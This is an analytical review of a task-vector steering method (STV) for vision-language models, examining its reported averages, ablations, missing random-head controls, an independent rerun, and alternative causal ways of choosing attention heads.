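Some of the averages printed in the paper don't match the scores in its columns. The mismatched averages are 72.11 for STV and 68.94 for MTV on Qwen-VL, and 76.04 for STV on Idefics2. They understate STV's lead over MTV, which is 4.8 points on Qwen-VL instead of 3.2, and 3.2 points on Idefics2 instead of 2.4.

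STV has the highest accuracy in every column, but just over half of its lead over MTV on each model comes from VizWiz. On the other four datasets, the lead averages 2.8 points for Qwen-VL and 2.0 for Idefics2. The smallest leads, 0.4 points on CUB and 1.1 on OK-VQA, are both with Idefics2 and could easily be noise. Ma and colleagues give no measure of spread, and MTV's accuracy on VizWiz had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across random seeds.

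MTV also achieves most of STV's improvement. On Qwen-VL, MTV gains 16.2 points over the model without examples, and STV gains 20.9. On the three classification datasets, where the model without examples is barely better than guessing, MTV adds more than 20 points. Inserting task vectors at all matters much more here than which of the two methods is used.

Whether STV improves Qwen-VL's accuracy on OK-VQA depends on which paper's baselines are used. Ma and colleagues report 61.9% for STV, compared with 60.5% for MTV and 54.6% with four examples. Huang and colleagues measured 62.0% for both baselines, which leaves STV with no gain. It is unclear why the two MTV figures differ, since most of the other MTV figures in the table are identical to those from Huang and colleagues. Even the accuracy without examples varies within Ma and colleagues' paper, from 57.8% in the main comparison to 58.6%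 in a later one. A lead of one or two points is weak evidence that STV is better when the same baseline can differ by seven points between papers.

MTV can also score much higher on VizWiz. Huang and colleagues reached 56.4% with 25 examples per prompt instead of four, though this took 2,500 examples in total. MTV reached 58.1% with examples that an algorithm picked to be representative of the dataset, almost the same as STV's score with ordinary examples. Selected examples raised STV's score by only 3.6 points, to 61.9%, so the gap between the methods shrinks from 12.7 points to 3.8 when both use them.

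Ma and colleagues' comparison with Qwen-VL given 32 examples is less informative than it looks, because the model's context can't hold that many. They list its accuracy as 49.8%, the same figure Huang and colleagues report for 25 examples, so the number probably comes from that 25-example result.

The second comparison is with fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights. Ma and colleagues say fine-tuning raises accuracy on VizWiz to 62.0% but lowers it on OK-VQA to 25.1%, while STV improves both. The two fine-tuning numbers match an experiment in which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on VizWiz and tested it on both datasets. STV's 61.9% on OK-VQA comes from the main comparison, which used examples from OK-VQA itself. The fine-tuned model had to transfer to a new dataset and STV apparently didn't, so the comparison can't support the claim that STV generalizes better.

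### What the ablation measures

In an ablation study of Qwen-VL on VizWiz, Ma and colleagues varied one part of their method at a time to measure its contribution. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 49.2% as they inserted vectors at more of the top-ranked heads, then fell sharply beyond about 300 heads. With the number of heads fixed at 300, accuracy improved as they increased the number of clusters per head to about 32. They attribute a gain of 14.0 percentage points to choosing where to insert vectors and 9.1 to choosing which vectors to insert.

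These numbers add up to the main result (35.2 + 14.0 + 9.1 = 58.3), which is odd because the stated defaults are 64 heads and 16 clusters. Either the headline figure comes from roughly 300 heads, or the default settings happen to give the same accuracy. The number of heads affects what we can conclude about location. If STV changes only 64 heads, or 6% of the model's total, that would suggest a small, well-chosen group is enough. With 300 heads it changes 29%, which must include many that respond only moderately to the examples.

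The 14.0-point gain is the difference between inserting vectors at high-delta heads and inserting none. It includes whatever the vectors would have achieved at other heads, so it doesn't isolate the value of choosing the right ones. MTV, which selects heads in a completely different way, gained 10.4 points over the same starting point.

The rise and fall of the curve doesn't support the ranking either, because nearly any ranking could produce it. Each inserted vector may add a little information about the style of answer, with diminishing returns, while each replaced head loses what it carried about the current question. At some point the losses exceed the gains, even if the heads are in random order. This could explain the drop beyond 300 heads, which Ma and colleagues say shows that untargeted intervention disrupts the model. To support the ranking, the curve for high-delta heads would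 have to lie above the curve for other heads.

A better way to read the ablation is to separate the choice of heads from the choice of vectors, since STV differs from MTV in both. The accuracies on VizWiz then fill three of four cells:

| Heads | Mean vectors | Vectors chosen from clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Found by MTV's search | 45.6% | Not reported |
| Largest activation deltas | 49.2%, probably | 58.3% |

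The 49.2% belongs in that cell only if the first part of the ablation used a single mean vector per head. Ma and colleagues don't say so, but it would explain why the two contributions add up exactly. If it did, replacing MTV's heads with high-delta heads adds 3.6 points and choosing among clusters adds the other 9.1, so the vectors would account for about 70% of STV's lead.

Even the 3.6 points are doubtful evidence for the ranking. The two sets of heads may differ in size, and using 300, the best value on the curve, favours STV if the curve and the final result use the same questions. MTV also averaged 48.3% in Huang and colleagues' tests when they took its mean vectors from 200 prompts instead of 100.

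The empty cell is for MTV's heads with vectors chosen from clusters. If that combination reached about 58%, the delta ranking would not improve accuracy once the vectors were fitted, and its advantage would be speed. If it reached about 55%, the contributions of heads and vectors would be additive.

### The missing control

Ma and colleagues report no results for random heads, layer-matched random heads or the heads with the smallest deltas. The appendix missing from the preprint might contain these results, but the version in the AAAI proceedings is no longer than the preprint. Without such a control, the experiments don't show that the gain comes from the delta ranking.

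The control is especially important because the second stage may find a useful combination even at poorly chosen heads. It has 16 options at each head and learns from the correct answers which to use. If some of those heads carry details of the question, it can select the centres that do the least harm. A fair test would rerun the second stage for every control set instead of moving the vectors fitted for the high-delta heads to the control heads.

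The heads with the smallest deltas are the easiest control to outperform. Their activations hardly change when examples are added, so a vector recorded with examples is close to one recorded without them. Inserting it removes information about the current question and adds almost nothing from the examples. If these heads gave a gain similar to that of the chosen heads, it would be strong evidence against the explanation that STV stores the effect of the examples.

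Comparing the selected heads with random heads is a harder test, because many random heads respond to examples to some extent. Comparing them with layer-matched random heads is harder still. If those heads did as well as the selected ones, the ranking would be useful for choosing layers but not for choosing heads within them.

Mean vectors are a sensible starting point because they need no training. A researcher could record every head's mean activation once, insert these means at the 64 heads with the largest deltas, and then do the same at 20 or more random sets of each kind. Several sets are necessary because results varied enormously between single random sets in Kadir and Sonntag's steering tests. Repeating the comparison with 300 heads would show whether the ranking still matters when STV replaces almost a third of the model's heads.

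### An independent rerun

In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) ran STV and MTV as baselines for their own method, STAVE. They adapted each method's released code to their own data split and ran everything three times.

The rerun isn't an exact replication. It used chat- or instruction-tuned versions of the two models, but Ma and colleagues mostly share their baselines with Huang and colleagues, who used the base version of Idefics2. The rerun's classification prompts contained no example images but named the two candidate classes in the question, so the model could answer from the names alone. The prompts in Huang and colleagues' code also name the classes. Without examples, Qwen-VL averaged about 83% on the three classification datasets, compared with 56% in Ma and colleagues' table, which left much less room for improvement.

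STV's advantage over MTV mostly disappeared. Its average over the five datasets was about one point higher than MTV's on Idefics2 and lower on Qwen-VL. STV still did better than MTV on VizWiz with Qwen-VL, but worse on Flowers and CUB. STV's gain over the model without examples was six to seven points on Idefics2, similar to the eight points in the original paper. On Qwen-VL, the gain was only three to four points, compared with 21 in the original paper, and STV was at most about one point better than putting four examples in the prompt.

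Some of the Qwen-VL results for these two methods also varied widely, with standard deviations above five points across the three runs, so a single run per dataset could easily put the wrong method ahead.

This result may not refute STV. Ding and colleagues had an interest in STAVE's success, and they tuned its learning rate for each model and dataset. They also report that STV stores about 8,000 numbers, which corresponds to 64 heads with 128 numbers each. If the original 58.3% required 300 heads, the rerun tested a weaker version of STV. Still, a method that reliably finds better locations should keep some advantage on a new split of the data, and STV kept none on Qwen-VL.

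### Fitting the values or choosing the place

Ding and colleagues conclude that fitting the inserted values to the correct answers matters more than choosing where to insert them. Their main evidence is that STAVE beat STV on average on both models, by more than three points on Idefics2, while storing the same amount of information per task. STAVE learns two vectors of 4,096 numbers each. It adds one to the last prompt token and the words that introduce the answer (such as "Answer:"), and adds the other to most remaining tokens. Gradient descent can adjust all 8,192 numbers, whereas STV can only pick from 16 recorded centres at each head.

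This fits the 9.1 points that STV gained from choosing among clusters. But the two methods differ in where they insert vectors as well as in the vectors' values. STAVE adds its vectors to the model's input, while STV overwrites the outputs of attention heads. The result is good evidence for STAVE as a whole, but weaker evidence about which of these differences matters.

Some of Ding and colleagues' tests suggest that the location matters. The gain shrank as they moved the vectors from the input to later layers. When they added the vectors after the last layer, accuracy fell below the unmodified model's on two of their four tests.

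They also ran a location control, which STV lacks, using Qwen2.5-VL on OK-VQA. They randomly divided the tokens into two groups of the same sizes as STAVE's and estimated how much a small update could reduce the loss. Giving each random group its own vector was at most 0.3% better than using a single vector for all the tokens. STAVE's grouping did better than the single vector, so its benefit comes from which tokens it groups together.

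Their analysis of the learned vectors may also explain the large gains on VizWiz. In Idefics2, on another set of visual questions, the first token of the correct answer often already ranked first among the task's possible answers, but the unmodified model almost never produced it. The vector at the end of the prompt made the model give an answer, and most of the change it caused at that position was the same for every question. A fixed vector can plausibly convey a format or make the model more likely to reply "unanswerable", but it can't contain information about a new photograph. Reporting STV's accuracy separately for answerable and unanswerable VizWiz questions would show how much of the 23-point gain over the unmodified Qwen-VL comes from learning when to decline.

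## Whether heads that change most are the heads that matter

STV relies on the assumption that the heads whose outputs change most are good places to insert vectors. That assumption runs together three claims about a head:

- The head responds to the examples, so its output changes when they precede the question.
- The answer depends on the head, so removing its output changes the answer.
- Inserting a vector at the head changes the answer to a question that has no examples.

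The activation delta measures only how much a head's activation changes when in-context examples are added. Testing whether the model depends on that head requires ablating it with the examples still in the prompt, and Ma and colleagues don't report such a test. Their accuracy results test the effect of inserting activations, but only for all the chosen heads at once.

### How the claims come apart

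Imagine a model with five heads that each output a single number. Its score for the right answer is

y = 10d + m + b + c

where d, m, b and c are the outputs of a decisive head, a main head, a backup head and a constant head. Later layers ignore the fifth head, so it doesn't appear in the formula. The backup head outputs 1 only when the prompt contains examples and the main head's output is zero.

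| Head | Output alone | Output with examples | Activation delta | Loss in y if removed | Gain in y from insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Main | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Decisive | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removal sets a head's output to zero while the examples are in the prompt. Insertion runs the query without the examples and replaces the head's output with the one it had when the examples were present. For the backup head, the inserted output is instead 1, the value it produces when the main head is missing.

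Only one claim is true of each of these heads. The ignored head's activation changes strongly when examples are added, but the answer doesn't depend on it, and inserting a vector there doesn't raise the score. The answer does depend on the constant head, whose activation doesn't change with the examples. The backup head's activation doesn't change either, and the answer doesn't depend on it in normal use, but inserting a vector there raises the score.

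With K = 2, ranking by activation delta selects the ignored head and the main head. Removing both does not reduce performance, because the backup head takes over. The decisive head ranks third, even though it has the largest effect in both tests.

Real models contain similar heads. Earlier work on GPT-2 small identified "backup name movers", which help to supply a name when the heads that normally do so are missing. With such backups, ablating one head can make it look useless even though the model was relying on it.

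### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers ran into a similar problem when they tried to edit facts in language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues corrupted the name of a fact's subject and then restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring states in the middle layers made the right answer much more likely again, so they edited facts by changing feed-forward weights in those layers.

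Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the restoration results for a fact had almost no relation to how well an edit at a given layer worked. The choice of layer predicted success far better. The place where a model carries a fact is therefore not necessarily the best place to change it.

Later evidence is mixed. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reports that edits hold up better when researchers confine them to the components that look up the fact than when they target components chosen mainly for preserving the model's output, which suggests that localization can help if it identifies the right mechanism. But Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that well-fitted edits at random locations could work as well as adjusting the whole model.

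That last result is a problem for STV because its second stage also fits what it inserts, and a gain after fitting is weak evidence that the heads were well chosen.

### Causal selection for function vectors

A more direct way to find useful heads is to measure each one's effect on the answer, as Todd and colleagues did for function vectors. Let ā be a head's average activation over prompts with correct examples, counting only those that the model answered correctly. The method inserts ā while the model processes a prompt with shuffled answers, and the head's causal indirect effect is

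CIE = P(right answer, with ā inserted) − P(right answer, without it)

If inserting ā raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.16, the effect is 0.06. Averaging this effect over shuffled prompts and then over tasks gives the average indirect effect (AIE), which is used to rank the heads. In GPT-J, the ten highest-ranked heads were mostly in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the answers in the examples.

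Shuffling the answers among the in-context examples removes many of the confounds that affect the activation delta. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) keeps the inputs, the set of answers and the question the same, and changes only which answer goes with which input. A head that responds only to the prompt's length, or to the kind of answer it contains, behaves almost identically in both prompts and gets a score near zero.

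Using shuffled examples as the control can also hide heads that matter. On six tasks, GPT-J answered 39.1% of questions correctly with shuffled examples and 5.5% with no examples, so even wrongly paired examples help a lot. A head's AIE score doesn't reflect the information that shuffled and correct examples share. On VizWiz, much of the benefit of examples probably comes from showing the style of answer and when to reply "unanswerable", so AIE could miss heads that help STV.

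AIE also measures the effect of inserting a head's activation, not whether the model depends on that head. The main head in the five-head model would score well if shuffling suppressed its output, even though removing the head when the prompt is correct does not reduce performance.

Unlike the activation delta, AIE has a sign, so a head that lowers the probability of the right answer gets a negative score even if its activation delta is among the largest in the model. This may matter in practice, because *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the heads behind function vectors into "writers" and "cancellers".

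AIE's drawback is that it needs a separate run for every head on every shuffled prompt. With 1,024 heads and 100 prompts, that is 102,400 runs, compared with about 200 for STV's ranking.

### Estimating the effect with gradients

Attribution patching makes this much cheaper by using the gradient, which measures how fast the answer's score changes as a head's activation changes. For a small change Δ in the activation, the effect on the score is approximately

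g · Δ = ‖g‖ ‖Δ‖ cos θ

where g is the gradient and θ is the angle between g and Δ. The activation delta keeps only ‖Δ‖. It leaves out how sensitive the answer is to the head and whether the change points in a helpful direction. In the five-head model, the gradient is 0 for the ignored head and 10 for the decisive one, so the estimated effects are 0 and 2, which are exactly right.

The approximation can be very good. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares it with full patching in Llama-3.1-70B and reports a correlation of 0.983 between estimated and measured effects. The two lists of top 20 heads overlapped by 95%. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, but that matters less for selecting the top heads if most heads have effects close to zero and their order is largely noise.

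*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses attribution patching to estimate how much each attention head in a multimodal model affects an internal feature that responds to a spatial relation, rather than the final answer. Two versions of the calculation, using gradients from different runs, gave mostly the same top heads, and only a small subset of heads scored notably high.

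STV could use the same idea with little extra work. Its second stage already requires correct answers, so one backward pass per question would give g in the query-only run. Multiplying g by the change in each head's activation would estimate the effect of inserting the with-examples activation at that head. The estimate would be less reliable for large changes, so it would make sense to check the top few hundred heads by inserting the activations directly.

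*Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) compares AIE with layer-wise relevance propagation, a more elaborate gradient method that works backwards from the answer and assigns each attention weight part of the credit. A head's score is the credit assigned to its attention from the last token to the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". The paper's prompts contained instructions instead of worked examples.

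Pham and colleagues tested three text models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, selecting 20 heads in each. With one list of heads for all tasks, the relevance method beat AIE by up to 19 percentage points in accuracy and processed samples about 500 times as fast. The two methods chose mostly different heads, and the ones they shared were in the middle layers. When the researchers chose heads separately for each task, the two methods gave comparable accuracy.

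Even two methods that both account for the answer can select different heads and work about equally well, so there may be no single correct list for the activation delta to recover. It would be fairer to judge the delta by how well its heads perform than by how many of them appear on another list.

The study also supports STV's choice to put each head's average back at that head. This scored up to 16 points higher than summing the averages and adding the result at a single layer, as Todd and colleagues had done.

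### Departure from average behaviour

Adler and colleagues provide the closest test of whether a score based on size finds causally important heads. Their method compares a head's output with the mean field, a prediction of what the head would output if it treated each token in its usual way. It doesn't compare two runs on the same question.

To build the prediction, they ran each model on about two million tokens of web text. For every pair of common tokens, they recorded how much attention the head usually pays from one to the other. They also recorded the average value vector of each token. For a new prompt, the prediction is

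ẑ = Σₜ âₜμₜ

where μₜ is the average value vector of token t, and âₜ is the usual attention to it, rescaled so that the weights in this prompt add up to one. The basic score is the cosine distance between the prediction and the head's real output z.

The difference splits exactly into two parts:

z − ẑ = Σₜ (aₜ − âₜ)vₜ + Σₜ âₜ(vₜ − μₜ)

Here aₜ and vₜ are the real attention weight and value vector. The attention term is large when the head attends to unusual positions. The value term is large when the tokens the head attends to carry information specific to this context.

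Suppose a head usually divides its attention equally between two tokens with average values (2, 0) and (0, 2), so its predicted output is (1, 1). In a new prompt, it puts 80% of its attention on the first token, and the second token's value is now (0, 3). The actual output is (1.6, 0.6), which differs from the prediction by (0.6, −0.4). The attention term contributes (0.6, −0.9) to this difference, and the value term (0, 0.5).

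Adler and colleagues found that heads' departures from their predicted outputs are related to in-context learning. In the Pythia models, replacing heads' outputs with the predicted ones barely changed the loss early in training. The replacement began to make a larger difference around the time induction heads form. These heads continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed it before.

But a departure can be large without any learning. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over its heads:

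| Prompt | Total departure | Attention part | Value part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequence | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Five worked examples | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary text | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Random tokens | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Random tokens produced a larger attention part than worked examples did, presumably because the usual attention weights fit such strange text poorly. The value part better distinguishes worked examples from random tokens. Splitting the activation delta in a similar way might help distinguish heads that pick up task information from heads that only react to a long or unusual prompt.

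#### Comparison with causal selection

To choose heads for function vectors, Adler and colleagues averaged each head's output at the final colon over a task's prompts and subtracted the output predicted for a colon in ordinary text. They ranked the heads by the length of the difference. Their score uses a different baseline from STV's. They also averaged before taking the length and measured the output after the output matrix, two of the alternatives that Ma and colleagues didn't test.

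Adler and colleagues compared this ranking with AIE on six simple word tasks, taking ten heads from each. They also compared two kinds of vector, the heads' average outputs and the same averages with the prediction subtracted. The table gives Gemma-2-2B's accuracy in percent on questions without examples, with the averages calculated from the columns:

| Task | Heads in common | Causal heads, average output | Causal heads, departure | Large-departure heads, average output | Large-departure heads, departure |
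|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2 | 57 | 82 | 79 | 76 |
| Capital city | 2–3 | 91 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| Past tense | 3 | 47 | 87 | 96 | 93 |
| Language | 2 | 27 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| Currency | 2–3 | 7 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| English to French | 2 | 0 | 10 | 38 | 26 |
| Average | | 38 | 58 | 42 | 39 |

The paper's abstract describes the two methods as comparable. Their averages are similar when each method uses its own kind of vector (38% and 39%), but the methods differ widely on individual tasks. The heads with the largest departures were useless for capitals and currencies, but better than the causal heads for translation and slightly better for the past tense. With the departure vectors, the causal heads averaged 58%, well above the best average for the heads with the largest departures.

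The lists of ten heads had only two or three in common. Chance would give about 0.5 in a model with 208 heads, so the overlap is small but above chance. The causal heads were concentrated in layers 12 to 15, while those that changed most were mostly in layers 6 to 9. This may be because earlier heads collect information from the examples and later heads pass it on in a form the rest of the model can use, but the experiment doesn't test this.

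The method of insertion doesn't explain the disagreement. The results above come from adding a single summed vector at one layer. When Adler and colleagues inserted a separate vector for each head, which is closer to what STV does, accuracy rose by about 13 points on average, but the large-departure heads still reached only about 20% on capitals and 0% on currencies.

Stability did not guarantee that the heads were good places to insert a vector either. Across three random splits of the data, the departure ranking kept seven to ten of its ten heads, including on the tasks where those heads had no effect.

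The results for GPT-J were more encouraging. On three tasks, the departure ranking recovered four to seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues published, compared with 0.2 expected by chance. Accuracy was about the same with either list, from 76 to 100%. Ten random heads gave at most 1%, so the choice of heads clearly mattered in this model.

However, ranking GPT-J's heads by the length of their average output, without subtracting anything, selected mostly the same heads, so the success in GPT-J may have little to do with measuring a change. In Gemma-2-2B, the unsubtracted ranking shared five or six heads with the departure ranking. Adler and colleagues argue that the subtraction matters because the unsubtracted heads failed on the capitals task, but the departure heads did little better on it.

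In GPT-2 small, inserting the capital-city vector made the model name a capital on all 120 test questions, but almost never the right one. The vector changed the answer's category without supplying the link between country and capital. Visual task vectors may also convey mainly the kind of answer expected.

All of these tasks use text, and most have a clear rule that a one-word answer can satisfy. The evidence suggests that a score based on the size of the change can find useful heads in some models and tasks but fail completely in others. It doesn't show which outcome is more likely for photographs with assorted questions.

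### Sensitive heads and critical heads

Andersen and colleagues distinguish context-sensitive heads, which behave differently when a prompt contains a particular pattern, from task-critical heads, which the model needs to solve the task. An induction head is usually both. A previous-token head is insensitive to context because it always attends to the token just before the current one, but some tasks depend on it.

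Heads that vary with context can depend on heads that don't. A previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head later uses those marks to find what came next. In the mean-field ranking of GPT-2's 144 heads, three induction heads were in the top 20, but the previous-token heads that supply them were near the bottom because they don't vary with context.

The activation delta can also miss previous-token heads. Such a head may be useful at tokens inside the examples, which have no counterpart in the query-only run. At the last token, the head attends to the same preceding word in both runs, so its output may barely change.

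Andersen and colleagues tested how much of a task the context-sensitive heads can perform by themselves. They kept the real activations of a chosen set of heads and replaced all others with activations from a prompt that lacked the necessary information. Performance is the share of the model's original preference for the right answer that survived. These results are for GPT-2 small, with the number of heads in brackets:

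| Task | Path patching | Contrastive-FLAP | Contrastive-FLAP and ordinary FLAP combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the indirect object | 97% (21) | 67% (22) | 93% (54) |
| Choose a later year | 80% (8) | 69% (31) | 73% (37) |
| Choose a pronoun | 75% (5) | 32% (29) | 69% (48) |
| Continue a repeated name | 93% (22) | 89% (45) | 89% (47) |
| Complete code documentation | 65% (46) | 69% (52) | 76% (60) |

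For the pronoun task, five heads chosen by their causal effect did more than twice as well as 29 chosen largely by how much they changed. The gap was smaller on the other tasks, and Contrastive-FLAP did slightly better on code documentation despite missing 28% of the heads that path patching found. Different sets of heads can evidently support the same behaviour, so path patching's list isn't the only correct one either.

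Andersen and colleagues attribute the benefit of combining the lists partly to critical heads that are insensitive to context. But leaving out a head whose output is the same in both prompts can't worsen the result of this test, because replacing that output changes nothing. The missing heads' outputs must therefore have differed at least a little. Some may attend in the same pattern each time but pick up different tokens, while others may resemble the decisive head in the five-head model, where a small change has a large effect.

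*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares the heads that AIE selects with heads that represent a concept in the same way whether a question is open-ended or multiple-choice. The two rankings had similar profiles across layers, but their top-20 lists shared almost no heads. Two heat maps can therefore have bright bands in the same layers even when their top heads differ.

### Attending to an image and passing on its content

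*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* makes a similar comparison in vision-language models. The task involves several images and a question about one of them, such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" The experiments used 4B and 8B versions of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, each with 1,152 heads.

The study ranks every head in two ways. Pointer heads are the ones that attend most to the correct image. To find writer heads, the researchers trained a small classifier on each head's output to pick the correct image out of 1,200. A head ranks high in this second ranking if its output contains enough information to identify the image, wherever that information came from.

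A head can often find the right image even if the model doesn't use it well. On a separate benchmark with ten images per question, one head put the most attention on the correct image 79 to 84% of the time, better than three dedicated image-search models, but the complete models answered only 66 to 68% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

The top 100 pointers and top 100 writers had 35 to 47 heads in common, versus about nine expected by chance. For heads only on the writer list, the classifier reached about its full accuracy using just what the heads took directly from the correct image. Removing that part cut accuracy by only about half, so other tokens must also have carried information about the image. This indirect route is the visual equivalent of an inherited change in the activation delta.

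The researchers then set the outputs of up to 30 heads to zero while the model processed the later part of the question. Removing heads that were on both lists lowered accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that were only writers had about the same effect as removing random heads, even though their outputs identified the correct image. The model apparently made little use of that information, at least at those tokens.

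The random heads came from the whole model, so they don't control for depth. The heads on only one list are a better comparison because many of them come from the same middle layers. There were also exceptions in InternVL3.5-8B, where removing 25 or more pure pointers often did at least as much damage as removing heads on both lists.

Showing that a head's output carries information about the example images wouldn't establish that the model uses that information, so an ablation is still necessary. Combining two criteria may help identify candidate heads. For instance, a head with a large activation delta that also attends to the examples' answers would be a more plausible candidate than one with a large delta alone.

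### What a list of heads leaves out

Even a list of causally important heads would not explain what each head computes or how it combines several examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* finds that, in simple text tasks, each example contributes a small signal about the task, and these signals roughly add up, with clearer examples receiving more weight than ambiguous ones. Two heads could have equal activation deltas even if one responded to all four examples and the other only to the last.

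The list does not include the feed-forward blocks, also called MLP layers. Andersen and colleagues note that recalling facts relies heavily on these blocks. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when inserted in late layers, which suggests that the vectors trigger further computation instead of supplying the answer directly. On OK-VQA, heads might carry the identity of an object to the last token while feed-forward blocks supply the fact about it.

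One could measure how much the later feed-forward blocks contribute by inserting vectors at the chosen heads while holding those blocks' outputs at the values they take when the model sees only the query. If the gain in accuracy disappeared, the blocks would be necessary for the gain.

The list may also reflect only one token position. In the masking tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, information from the image reached the last token through the question's tokens, so a list based on the last token could miss heads that processed the visual information earlier.

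Joint effects are the hardest to capture. The interaction between two heads is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. For the main and backup heads in the five-head model, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so tests of single heads miss the effect entirely. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, too many to test one by one, and larger groups can also interact.

Removing heads in growing groups is more practical. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* uses this approach because patching one head and removing a set are different interventions. For STV, the test would keep the examples in the prompt and remove the 8, 16, 32 and then 64 heads with the largest deltas. It would also remove many layer-matched random sets of each size for comparison. If accuracy fell toward the query-only level much faster than with the random sets, the model's use of the examples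 would depend on the context-sensitive heads as a group. The test would also need to include questions without examples, to check that the ablation hadn't simply damaged the model's ability to answer.
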